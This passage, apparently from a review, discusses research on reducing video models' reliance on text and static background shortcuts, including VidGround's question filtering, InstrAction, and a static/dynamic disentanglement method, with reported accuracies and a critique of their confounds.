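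For their method, VidGround, Zhang and colleagues removed every training question that GPT-5-mini could answer from the text alone, which left 181,710 of the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and compared it with a model trained on the full set. The table gives average accuracy on three video tests.

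| Frames per video | Before training (%) | Full set (%) | Filtered set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

At 64 frames, training on the filtered set gave a score 6.2 points higher than training on the full set, but only 2.3 points higher than no further training. The first gap is larger because training on the full set made the model worse. On questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text, VidGround scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than the original model. It also did slightly better on two tests with still images, so filtering had no obvious downside.

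The questions answerable from text may not fully explain why training on the full set gave worse results. The full-set scores are identical to those of Video-R1, an existing model, and Zhang and colleagues treat the two as the same. Video-R1's developers prepared data for a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues mention no such stage for VidGround. A supervised version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 2 to 4 points below the original, so this stage could account for part of the difference. Training on the full set with VidGround's exact procedure would show whether it does.

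The filter is also designed to detect reliance on text, not on spurious visual cues. A question about whether guests are celebrating would pass if GPT-5-mini couldn't answer it without the picture, even if the cake alone were enough to answer it. To remove such questions, a developer could also show a model the picture with the people covered and discard the questions it still answers correctly.

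### Separating static from moving information

Architectural remedies are meant to prevent the model from using the shortcut. *InstrAction* adds a component that condenses a video into a few vectors meant to represent actions, and training tasks that link those vectors to verbs. With ViCLIP, the hard negatives alone raised the verb score from 14.7% to 40.7%, and adding the component and training tasks brought it to 45.1%. On a test of identifying the correct order of actions, the hard negatives raised accuracy from 30.0% to 37.2%, and the additions raised it to 44.7%. The hard negatives therefore accounted for most of the gain on verbs and about half of the gain on order.

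Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, went further and tried to separate the two kinds of information inside the model. They trained two networks side by side. One received normal videos. The other could use only static information, for example because it received the frames in random order or copies of a single frame. In effect, they trained the first network to minimise

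loss = action error − β × scene error + λ × dependence

The scene error is high when a classifier can't identify where the video was filmed from the network's features. The dependence measures how much those features have in common with the other network's, and β and λ set how much each term counts. Training therefore pushed the first network to recognise the action from features that contained as little information as possible about the setting.

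The researchers tested this on TimeSformer, which is a video classifier, not a VLM. They divided its accuracy on videos with the people removed by its accuracy on the intact videos. On UCF101, a dataset of 101 kinds of action, one version reduced this ratio from 69.2% to 60.9%, while accuracy on intact videos barely changed (91.8% to 91.6%). On 32 actions that people find hard to recognise when the frames are out of order, the ratio fell from 77.0% to 66.5%, but accuracy on intact videos also fell, from 80.9% to 73.9%.

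The method reduced reliance on the background without removing it. When the researchers pasted people onto the background of a different action, the same version named the person's action in 25.5% of the UCF101 videos, up from 19.6%. The scene classifier's contribution is also unclear, because a version without it did equally well on UCF101.

In social scenes, separating static from moving information could remove social cues as well as props. A clenched fist, a tearful face or a turned back is visible in a single frame, so the static network would represent it along with the cake, and the other network is trained to share nothing with the static one. For social questions, it would make more sense to separate people from their surroundings, as in the classifier that received a cut-out of the person alongside the full video, although that only slightly reduced its background errors.
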